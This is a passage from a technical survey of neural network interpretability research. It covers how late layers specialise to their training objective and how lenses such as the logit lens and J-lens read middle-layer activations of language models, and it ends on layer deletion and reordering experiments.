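Neural collapse concerns the last layer, but Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that similar compression can occur across more than half of a network's layers. They trained image classifiers on small datasets and put a linear probe on every layer. Most of the separation between categories happens in the early layers, which they call the extractor. The compression happens in the tunnel, which begins at the layer where a probe first reaches 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset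 of tiny photographs in ten categories, the tunnel began at layer 7 of 19 in VGG-19, a plain stack of layers, and at layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet.

On familiar data, accuracy stayed roughly level throughout the tunnel. For unfamiliar data, the researchers trained probes on ten categories from another dataset, CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then fell. The activations also varied in fewer directions as accuracy fell, down to about ten in the plain networks, the number of categories in the training task.

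Extra capacity lengthens the tunnel. In simple fully connected networks, the tunnel began at layer 4 regardless of the total number of layers, so every added layer became part of it. Wider layers usually lengthened it too, as did training on fewer categories. The number of training photographs made little difference. This suggests that the network builds its features in as few layers as it can and that the remaining layers mostly compress them.

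The surplus layers still matter in a network trained with them. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values, accuracy dropped badly. But shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one if they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

It is less clear whether the tunnel's weights are specific to the task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five. The extractor from the first task scored 92.0 percent on that task with its own tunnel and 92.5 percent with the tunnel from the second task. The tunnel therefore seemed to compress whatever it received into five clusters. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues tried the same swap with a ResNet and two sets of 50 ImageNet categories. Accuracy on the first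 task fell from 74.4 to 54.3 percent. With more categories and larger photographs, the tunnel had apparently learned something specific to its task.

Harun and colleagues also showed that long tunnels result partly from small, uniform datasets. They trained 64 networks and measured how much of the best layer's accuracy on unfamiliar data remained at the last hidden layer. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised this share from 64 to 78 percent. Larger images also helped, and the number of training categories had the greatest effect. It hardly mattered whether the network was convolutional or a transformer. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and both were weak. Harun and colleagues conclude that more diverse training data lengthens the extractor until no tunnel is left.

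These networks have no tunnel, which seems to conflict with Yosinski's finding that late ImageNet layers transfer worst. The results differ partly because Harun's linear probes are a harder test for early layers than Yosinski's retraining. A late layer can therefore score best with a probe even if it has lost information that an early layer retains.

### Projection heads

In contrastive learning, a network learns from images without labels. It receives two altered copies of the same photograph, perhaps cropped differently and with different colours. Training makes the vectors for the two copies similar, and different from the vectors for other photographs. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) put a small extra network, called a projection head, between the main network and the contrastive loss, then discarded it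 after training. A linear probe did over 10 percent better on the layer before the head than on the head's output.

They suggested that the contrastive loss removes information from the head's output. If the two copies often differ in colour, for example, the head can reduce the loss by ignoring colour. This makes copies of the same photograph easier to match, but ripe and unripe tomatoes harder to tell apart. In *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025), Ouyang, Hu and colleagues give this idea a theoretical basis, arguing that an effective head filters out whatever the contrastive objective doesn't need.

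*Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) examines the practice of cutting off a network's last layers, known as the head. In its ImageNet tests, probes did up to 30 percentage points better before the head than after it. The researchers suspected that this gap came from a mismatch between the training task and the later task. To test this, they kept the contrastive loss but paired two different photographs from the same ImageNet category, instead of two copies of one photograph. The network was then learning to group images by category, as the probe had to do. As they had predicted, the head's output now did better on ImageNet than the layer before it.

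This is particularly good evidence that the objective matters, because the loss formula and the architecture stayed the same. Pairing each photograph with similar ones that another trained network chose without labels also narrowed the gap on several tasks.

The same effect appears in networks without a projection head. Bordes and colleagues trained one on computer-generated scenes to predict how an object was rotated. Probes for rotation did best at the last layer, but probes for the spotlight's position did best three to five layers earlier. The spotlight's position affects the image but isn't part of what the network was trained to predict.

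Projection heads help to separate two possible causes of specialisation, a layer's depth and its distance from the loss. In a network without a head, the last layer is both the deepest and the closest to the loss. Adding a head leaves that layer's depth unchanged but puts a few layers between it and the loss. The layer then transfers much better than the head's output, so distance from the loss seems to matter more than depth. However, the best layer to take features from varies. On satellite photographs, for example, the first layer of the head did better than the layer before it.

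### Perception Encoder

A network can also develop something like a projection head without anyone adding one. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of image and video models from Meta. The largest has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. It learned by matching pictures with captions, so its loss depended on a single vector for each picture.

In tests on many other tasks, the best features were usually well before the output. Following an object through a video worked best at about layer 32, finding objects and estimating distances at around layer 40, and answering questions about pictures at layer 47. Performance on most tasks then fell quickly towards layer 50, but less so on tasks close to the training task.

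Bolya and colleagues also connected a language model to three layers of the image network in turn. They kept the language model's weights frozen and fine-tuned the image network to work with it. For questions about text in images, the scores were 65.5 at layer 41, 65.9 at layer 47 and only 56.6 at layer 50. Captioning, the task most like the image network's original training, instead improved with depth, scoring 112.8, 115.7 and 116.7 on a scale that can exceed 100.

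They describe the late layers as a decoder that turns general features into the one vector the loss requires. They traced the late layers' trouble with object tracking to a change in attention. Up to layer 32, attention stays mostly local. From layer 33, all parts of the image attend to a few background patches, which seem to collect information about the whole picture. This information is useful for matching a caption but not for following one small object from frame to frame.

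In a smaller version of the model, a series of changes to training raised the score for finding objects by almost 10 points in the best layer, which was in the middle, while the last layer soon stopped improving. Two of the changes, larger batches and a different training algorithm, helped the model reduce its loss but didn't improve the best layer.

The decline at the end is also reversible. Bolya and colleagues removed the last three layers, attached a language model and trained the combination on 70 million examples. The new last layer was then the best in every group of tasks, including finding the object a phrase refers to, a task the new training didn't include. They conclude that general features had moved from the middle to the end. However, this training changed the whole network, so some of those features may have been new. Either way, a last layer can be general if its training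 task is broad enough.

### When the target resembles the input

The same argument applies to language models, where the target is a word. Suppose $h$ is the vector that enters the output step and $w_v$ is the output vector for token $v$. The model's probabilities then satisfy

$$h \cdot (w_v - w_u) = \ln \frac{p_v}{p_u}$$

for every pair of tokens $u$ and $v$. GPT-2 XL has tens of thousands of tokens but only 1,600 numbers in $h$, so these equations normally determine $h$ completely. Two texts that lead to exactly the same probabilities must have the same final vector, whatever else is different about them. Unlike ResNet-50, a typical language model has no spare directions at the end in which to keep other information.

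In the middle layers, a fact that is irrelevant to the next word may still be worth keeping, because a token ten words later can use attention to retrieve it from the vector at the earlier position. After the final attention step, the model uses the vector only to predict the next word, so information that doesn't affect that prediction has no further use.

The last layer may still perform well on other tasks, because the probabilities of thousands of unlikely words can reveal a lot about a text. For example, the words a model expects throughout an article on football would reveal the topic. The decline at the end could therefore be small. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 24 text classification tasks. The residual stream at 60 percent depth beat the last layer in eight of the models,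 but only by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. In the smallest Llama model, it was 1.1 points worse. The gains were larger, at 2.0 to 3.5 points, when the researchers used the rescaled copy of the stream that the feedforward part takes as input. Some of the apparent effect of depth may therefore depend on which vector within a layer the researchers probe.

The target also determines whether late features resemble the input again. They should when the target has the same form as the input, and most strongly when the model has to reproduce something about the position it is processing.

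| Training task | Target | Prediction for the last layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a photograph | one category | no return to the input | activations cluster by category |
| Match a photograph with a caption | one vector for the whole picture | no return | tracking gets worse after layer 32 |
| Predict the next pixel | a pixel | return to pixel-like features | information about image categories declines |
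| Fill in a masked word | the word at this position | return to the identity of that word | information about it recovers in the top layers |
| Predict the next word | the word at the next position | return to words, but not to the current one | information about the current word keeps falling |

The last two rows show the difference most clearly. Masked-word models recover the identity of the word at each position, as Voita's team found, because that is the word they are trained to predict. Next-word models also predict a word, but it is the one that follows. General features do not return in either case. The late layers contain only the parts of the input that help to predict the target, so the first and last layers can resemble each other even if generality rises and falls only once.

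MAE and BEiT, image transformers trained to fill in hidden patches, are possible counterexamples because their last layers still did best in Skean's tests. MAE's result is easy to explain because the model reconstructs pixels with a separate decoder, which researchers normally discard after training, much like a projection head. BEiT predicts a code for each hidden patch directly from its last layer, so the argument doesn't explain its result.

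### Changing the objective, the data and the architecture

Neural collapse can't be the general cause of specialisation. It develops after a network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, which a language model can't do for next words because the same text can continue in many ways. Yet language models' last layers tend to do worse than their middle ones. Spare capacity isn't the general cause either, though it can lengthen the specialised part of a classifier.

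Diverse training data reduces specialisation in classifiers, but Perception Encoder learned from billions of varied images and its late layers still specialised. Harun and colleagues tested their classifiers only on other classification tasks. Bolya and colleagues also tested Perception Encoder on tracking and distance estimation, which have little in common with its training task of matching images to captions. More diverse data may therefore help mainly when the later task has the same form as the training task.

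The best layer to probe also depends on how well training matches later use. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes to classify clean photographs, then tested them on versions with noise, blur or other damage. The more severe the damage, the earlier the best layer was. Across 15 image models and 18 datasets, choosing a better place to probe also helped most on the datasets that were hardest for the models, such as simple drawings. The benefit was smaller for models trained on more data, but those models also differed in other ways, so the amount of data may not be the reason.

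The effect occurs across architectures, in convolutional networks and transformers, and even in models of molecules. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) reports that using the best intermediate layer improved results by 8.5 percent on average, even after fine-tuning. This figure is somewhat exaggerated because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that the choice of layer can still matter after fine-tuning, whereas the choice of loss hardly mattered after fine-tuning in Kornblith's experiments. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that architecture can still affect other properties of the late layers, such as how clean their neurons are.

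Only the effect of the training objective is consistent across all these comparisons. Layers close to the loss represent what the training target requires, and they do badly on tasks that need something else. In another experiment, Odonnat and colleagues probed an image model before and after fine-tuning it on a new dataset. When that dataset was very different from the original training data, the middle layers did best before fine-tuning. Afterward, accuracy rose with depth through the last layers. A developer may therefore need to search again for the best layer to probe after fine-tuning.

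## Reading the middle layers of language models as words, 2020 to 2026

Several methods turn the activations of a language model's earlier layers into words by applying the model's output step, or a modified version of it, to those layers. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) calls these methods lenses, using the term loosely for almost anything that turns activations into output that people can more or less interpret. Unlike a probe, which can find only the property it was trained to find, a lens does not require a researcher to choose a property in advance. It can therefore help locate the depth at which activations shift from representing general content to representing the next word.

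### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. The method stops the model after layer $\ell$ and applies the output step straight away:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix of output vectors, one row per token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step. The result is the probability the model would give each token if the remaining layers added nothing.

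In GPT-2's later layers, the readings were plausible guesses at the next word and improved from layer to layer. In the early layers, they were mostly nonsense or very crude guesses. One reason is that the lens skips the remaining layers, which do most of the calculation. Early layers may also store information along directions that later layers can use but the output step can't. Suppose layer 3 uses a direction to record that the subject is plural, and that direction happens to lie close to the output vectors for "Thursday" and "umbrella". The lens will list those two words, even if layer 20 correctly uses the direction to make "were" more likely.

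Even the input word is usually missing from readings of the early layers. This is surprising because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, so the lens would read an unchanged vector as the input token. The first layers must therefore change the vector considerably.

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for such changes with the tuned lens, which replaces $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before the output step. For each layer, training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ until the reading matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This makes early readings more reliable as predictions of the output, but less useful for studying intermediate steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model must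 identify the animal as a spider before it can recall the number of legs. If a middle layer represents "spider", and this reliably predicts the answer "eight", training will push the tuned lens to show "eight". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts like this.

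### A middle shared between languages

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained mostly on English text. They gave the models tasks that involved no English, such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. At each layer, they compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent, "flower". Neither word was likely in roughly the first half of the layers. The English word then became more likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last layers.

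This doesn't necessarily mean that the model translates into English and back. The logit lens can only label an activation with the words whose output vectors are closest to it. If the middle layers represent the idea of a flower independently of any particular language, "flower" may be the closest label because English dominated the training. Wendler and colleagues preferred an explanation of this kind, in which the middle layers represent concepts in a space closer to English than to other languages.

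Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* avoids this ambiguity by comparing features without converting them into words. The researchers ran paragraphs on many topics, along with their French and Chinese translations, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They used a learned dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into features. At each layer, they counted the features that were active somewhere in both versions of a paragraph and divided by the number active in either. For example, if the English version activates 400 features and the French one 300, with 200 in common, the overlap is 200 out of 500, or 0.4. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, since some features are active in almost any text.

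The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese.

These results show a single rise and fall in abstraction. It is unsurprising that abstraction is low in the first and last layers, because the model has to read and write words that differ between languages. A feature shared between languages is general in a limited sense, since a probe that relies on it should work on French text after training only on English. But the count of shared features doesn't show whether the middle layers are better for tasks unrelated to translation.

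### How the J-lens works

The J-lens measures the typical effect of the later layers instead of ignoring them or training a substitute. Wes Gurnee, the first author of the J-lens paper, also led the 2023 study of neurons in seven language models.

Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. For a very small nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in number $i$ of the final stream per unit of change in number $j$ at layer $\ell$. The J-lens uses an average of these matrices:

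$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; t \le t'} \; \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L}(t')}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell}(t)}.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $p$ stands for one of 1,000 passages similar to the text used in training, and $t'$ covers the nudged position and every later one. The result is one square matrix per layer, which would be 1,600 by 1,600 for GPT-2 XL. Researchers compute it once and can then read any activation $h_\ell$ with

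$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Sorting the scores gives a list of the words that the activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later in the text.

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged. At the nudged position, the full Jacobian is $I$ plus a matrix describing how the later layers respond to the nudge. Close to the output, few layers are left to respond, so the two lenses agree closely. They diverge in earlier layers, where the J-lens can give meaningful words at depths where the logit lens doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens useful, and it reveals much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably.

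Averaging is important because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the general tendency to mention a concept with the concept's role in that prompt. In the question about webs, a nudge towards "spider" might mainly raise the score of "eight", while in a story about Halloween it would raise other words. Suppose the nudge raises "spider" by 1 point in each of 100 prompts, and raises "eight" by 5 points in the prompt about webs but not at all in the others. In the prompt about webs, "eight" rises five times as much as "spider", but over all 100 prompts it rises by an average of only 0.05 points, compared with 1 for "spider". Averaging therefore removes most of the effects specific to one context and leaves the concept's own name.

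In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed words such as "fruit" and "imagery" at intermediate layers, and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readings went from "arithmetic" through "nine" to "seven". In both cases, the readings in the last few layers switched to "edly", the part of the word the model was about to write.

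### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

To find where such changes generally happen, Gurnee and colleagues first compared the J-lens vectors at different depths. These vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, so each layer has one for every token in the vocabulary. If two tokens' vectors point in similar directions, an activation that raises one token's score will tend to raise the other's. They numbered Sonnet 4.5's layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is at a depth of 0.38.

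Their measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares how the words are arranged relative to one another. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation with tables. After subtracting the average vector, one table $K$ per layer records how far each pair of words points the same way, so that "cat" might be close to "dog" and far from "Tuesday". The similarity of layers $A$ and $B$ is then the cosine between their tables:

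$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 if the arrangement is the same in both layers, even if one is a rotated copy of the other.

In Sonnet 4.5, the comparisons showed three blocks of similar layers: an early one covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle one and a short one at the end. Gurnee and colleagues call them sensory, workspace and motor. The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a proposal in neuroscience that the brain has a small shared store of information that many specialised processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues also use four other statistics to describe how the readings change between the blocks.

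| Statistic | Sensory layers | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's actual next token | almost never | slowly rising | steep rise |
| How strongly the reading favours a few words (excess kurtosis) | about zero | high | falls |
| How long the top word stays the same from token to token | about chance | longest | back towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors use | small | most of them | rises slightly again |

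Excess kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a set of scores. It is 0 for scores that follow a bell curve, as random readings roughly might. If 99 out of 100 words score 0 and the last one scores 10, the excess kurtosis is about 95. The values near zero in the sensory layers suggest that the J-lens readings there are little more than noise. The third statistic is the best evidence that the middle layers hold something more abstract than individual words. In a text about cooking, the words change at every token but the topic may stay the same for pages, so a reading that tracks the topic should persist longer than one that tracks the words.

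Together, the measurements place the workspace between about layers 38 and 92. These boundaries are approximate because the researchers measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 points apart, with just two after layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues note that this spacing also makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some models the transitions were more gradual, and some blocks contained smaller blocks.

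The smaller blocks mean that the arrangement of word vectors changes within a region. This could happen without any return to task-specific features, so the blocks don't show that features alternate. For features to alternate, the readings would have to become tied to the next token partway through and then become abstract again. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings persist across tokens in a single band and switch to the next token once, near the end.

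None of these statistics directly measures generality. A closer measure is how strongly the next layer's feedforward part responds to a given direction compared with a random one. For J-lens vectors, this ratio was about 1 before the workspace, rose to roughly 10 within it and fell again in the final layers. For the vectors that individual neurons write, it stayed near 1 at every depth. J-lens vectors also connected to more neurons in later layers than other directions did, so many different calculations may be able to use them. Consistent with this, swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the currency. However, the model learned all of these tasks in training, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the features would transfer to new tasks.

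### Ambiguous inputs

Since the four statistics and the similarity blocks all depend on the J-lens, the boundary near layer 38 could mark the point where the method starts to work and not a change in the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore designed a test that could locate the boundary without the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for the two names, the model received

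$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

with $\alpha$ increasing from 0 to 1. There were sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences.

At every layer, the researchers measured where the resulting activation $h(\alpha)$ lay on the line between the activations for the two pure inputs:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

By construction, this value is 0 for pure $B$ and 1 for pure $A$. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a mixture with 30 percent of country $A$ would give about 0.3. From around layer 38, the value stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly when $\alpha$ crossed a threshold, so the model was in effect representing only one of the two countries. The switch stayed about as sharp in later layers.

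The match with the boundary from the J-lens is good evidence that something in the model changes at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Janiak and colleagues, who gradually changed one input into another and found that activations in the middle layers stayed nearly constant over long stretches, with sharp jumps between them. However, a mixture of two country names never occurs in real text, so the model's response to it may not be typical. The test also doesn't show whether the chosen country representation is useful for many tasks, or where the workspace ends.

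On the same inputs, the J-lens began to list the country within the first few layers when the input was unambiguous, but only by layer 38 for the most ambiguous mixtures. Some content is therefore readable well before the workspace begins, at least when it corresponds to a word in the input.

### What the J-lens misses

Even within the workspace, the J-lens leaves most of a layer's activation unexplained. To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation as a positively weighted sum of a few of them. They kept adding vectors until another one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors. Beyond what the same number of random directions could explain, these vectors accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

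Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than twenty-five ideas. When the model read a list that began with "shark", the J-lens also listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". As the model read a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in the readings, including words it hadn't yet reached. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. The vectors for many animals may together represent the general concept "animal" rather than a memory of each word.

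Much of the remaining activation concerns grammar and other low-level information, but that doesn't make it task-specific. Li and Subramani's probes could recover a word's inflection at nearly every layer. A feature that helps with many grammatical tasks is general even if it never appears in a J-lens reading, so the workspace may not contain every general feature.

The readings can also miss a concept that the model is using, so a concept's absence from them is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for that word, the model correctly produced an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top readings for the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The information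 was available both times, but its name appeared only when the answer required it.

The J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because each vector corresponds to one token. A phrase such as "prompt injection", meaning hidden instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words, and some concepts may have no good single-token name. The list also doesn't show how the words relate, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that a dog bit a man or that a man bit a dog. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readings make no sense to them, and that they can't always tell whether these are noise or content they don't recognise.

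The distinction between workspace and motor layers has a similar weakness. Predictions of the next token sometimes also appear in the middle layers, though less reliably than at the end. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they drew the late boundary after looking at the statistics and have no principled definition that separates an intermediate thought from a word the model is about to produce.

### Are the early layers really empty?

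Gurnee and colleagues also don't know whether the sensory layers lack concepts that the model could put into words, or whether the J-lens fails to read them. Both are plausible. The model may need several layers to form such concepts. The J-lens also approximates all the later layers with a single averaged matrix, which is likely to be least accurate where the most layers remain. The similarity blocks can't settle the question, because early layers could resemble one another in either case.

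Improvements to the method could help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians, which distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also borrows a change from the R-lens, another variant, aimed at more faithful readings in early layers. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the original lens or the R-lens. If such lenses reveal meaningful concepts well before layer 38, some of the apparent emptiness of the earlier layers will have been an artefact of the method. The ambiguous inputs would still be evidence that something changes around that depth, but not that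 abstract content starts there.

Results from open models support the three blocks but not every idea about the workspace. Elie repeated the layer comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and found an early block, a long middle block and a small late block. An AI model ran most of Elie's experiments almost on its own, and Elie does not claim expertise in the field, so the results need confirmation. The agreement is still useful because other researchers can check it on the same open model.

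Elie's more original test measured how long the effect of a nudge lasts. If the middle layers hold on to information, we might expect a nudge there to influence the output for longer than one elsewhere. In six open models, at most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reached the next token, and for nudges to the last layers, only 3 to 6 percent did. Beyond that token, effects from the early layers faded most slowly and those from the last layers fastest, with the middle in between. In texts of 128 tokens, the middle layers' effects seemed to level off after about a dozen tokens. This was largely due to the short texts, since the effects kept declining when Elie measured two of the models again with texts of 4,096 tokens.

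The slow fading of changes made in the early layers makes sense, because every later layer can use attention to pick them up. It doesn't contradict Gurnee's finding that topics persist in the middle layers. A model could renew its representation of a topic at each token, so the topic would persist even though a single change faded. But Elie's result is evidence against thinking of the middle layers as a store where information lasts longer than it would in other layers.

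The position of the late boundary also seems to vary. In all six open models, a nudge's effect on later tokens dropped sharply at a depth of 0.6 to 0.7, which Elie treats as the end of the middle band. In Sonnet 4.5 the workspace ends at about 0.92. The large difference in model size or the different measurements could explain the gap.

### Neurons with stable outputs

In a November 2026 study of individual neurons, Shone and Dunlap found more continuity across the three regions than would be expected if each used its own internal code. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them.

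One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the answer "John" both when the model has to name a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic if judged by these inputs, but its effect is the same in both cases. An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Someone who looked up the vector and ignored the sign would misread the neuron's effect.

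Shone and Dunlap also used neurons' outputs to estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. They interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, so the estimate probably depends on how well single words can describe those vectors. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

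The "John" neuron is probably no more general than the "boat" detector in Cammarata's audit. It is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, close to the output, and it contributes a name the model is about to produce.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This consistency is useful because a vector stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it, and layers at very different depths may use it.

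Stable directions are compatible with changing content. As a rough approximation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_i f_i(\ell)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is a fixed direction for concept $i$ and $f_i(\ell)$ is how strongly the layer represents it. Each direction can keep its meaning at every depth while the strengths change, much as the letters on a keyboard stay in place while someone types different words. In the question about webs, the strength of "spider" might peak in the middle and that of "eight" near the end. The rise and fall of general features would then come from changes in which directions are active, without a new code for each region.

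The directions can't be perfectly fixed, or the logit lens would work better in early layers. A slow drift would explain part of its failure. Suppose the direction for "spider" turned by 2 degrees per layer, always the same way. After 10 layers, its cosine with the original direction would still be 0.94, so moving a neuron's output 10 layers would hardly change its meaning. After 30 layers, the cosine would be only 0.5, and a lens that used the final layer's directions would miss much of the signal. The J-lens corrects for this drift because it measures how each layer's directions affect the final layer.

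Shared directions also explain why the boundary between workspace and motor layers is hard to define. The direction for "seven" might mean that the model is holding the result of a calculation, or that it is about to write the word. If both uses share a direction, a researcher can't tell them apart just by seeing "seven" in a reading, and would have to check whether the word persists over the following tokens and whether the model writes it next.

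## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers, 2024 to 2026

If layers at different depths use much the same directions in the residual stream, a layer should still work fairly well on a vector that reaches it too early or too late. Researchers can test this by changing the order in which a trained model runs its layers. The drop in performance also gives some idea of whether the layers have distinct roles. If each layer performs a specialised step, removing one should break the model, but if the layers make similar small adjustments, the model should mostly keep working.

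### Removing or moving one layer

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, either deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then compared each edited model's next-token predictions with the original's, without retraining.

The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted or moved. Either change ruined every model, which then spread its predictions over a very large number of words. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Edits to the middle layers did the least harm, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one.

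### The four proposed stages

Because the effects differed between the two ends and the middle, Lad and colleagues proposed that a language model works in four stages. They looked for signs of each stage in sixteen models from five families.

They call the first stage detokenization. Many words reach the model in pieces, and the early layers have to join these before the model can do much with the meaning. Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens in these layers and spreads out in deeper ones. One attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B seems to specialise in joining pieces. At the last piece of a word such as "refurbishments", it attends most strongly to the first piece, but it doesn't show this pattern in sequences of unrelated tokens.

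In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds features of the context. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. At that peak, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions of the next token, so the model represented the word's meaning well before its next-token prediction became confident.

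The third stage, prediction ensembling, starts around the midpoint, where the logit lens begins to favour particular words. From there, the researchers found more and more "prediction neurons", whose output vectors strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, with the most about 85% of the way through the model. To test whether these neurons work as a group, the researchers used probes on them to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than single ones and occasionally better than the model itself, though the comparison with the model is a little unfair because the probe had to answer only this one question.

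In the last stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber the prediction neurons. The feedforward parts also make larger additions to the residual stream. As a test, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating blocks from the second half made the final prediction more confident than repeating earlier ones, and repeating blocks at a depth of 0.8 to 0.9 also improved benchmark scores.

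The sequence has one general stretch, in the second stage, and roughly resembles the sensory, workspace and motor regions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only the test of word meanings provides evidence about generality, and it covers one task. The evidence for the other stages concerns attention and next-token prediction. Lad and colleagues also say that the stage boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

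### Running the middle layers out of order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made much larger edits, mainly to Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-large. They compared the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line. One is good at birds and another at wheels, and each either adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on unchanged. If the painters understand each other's work, the picture should survive some changes to the line.

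The table ranks six ways of editing a block of middle layers, from best to worst, by how well the edited models did on standard tests.

| Edit | How the block runs |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | all layers work on the same input, their outputs are averaged, and the average goes through again, three times in all |
| Random order | each layer runs once, in shuffled order |
| Reverse order | each layer runs once, last to first |
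| Parallel | all layers work on the same input once, and the model averages their outputs |
| Skip | no layer in the block runs |
| Repeat the centre | every layer becomes a copy of the middlemost one |

Performance declined gradually under most of these edits, so the middle layers can evidently use one another's output. But they are not interchangeable. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced the models to guessing, which was much worse than skipping them.

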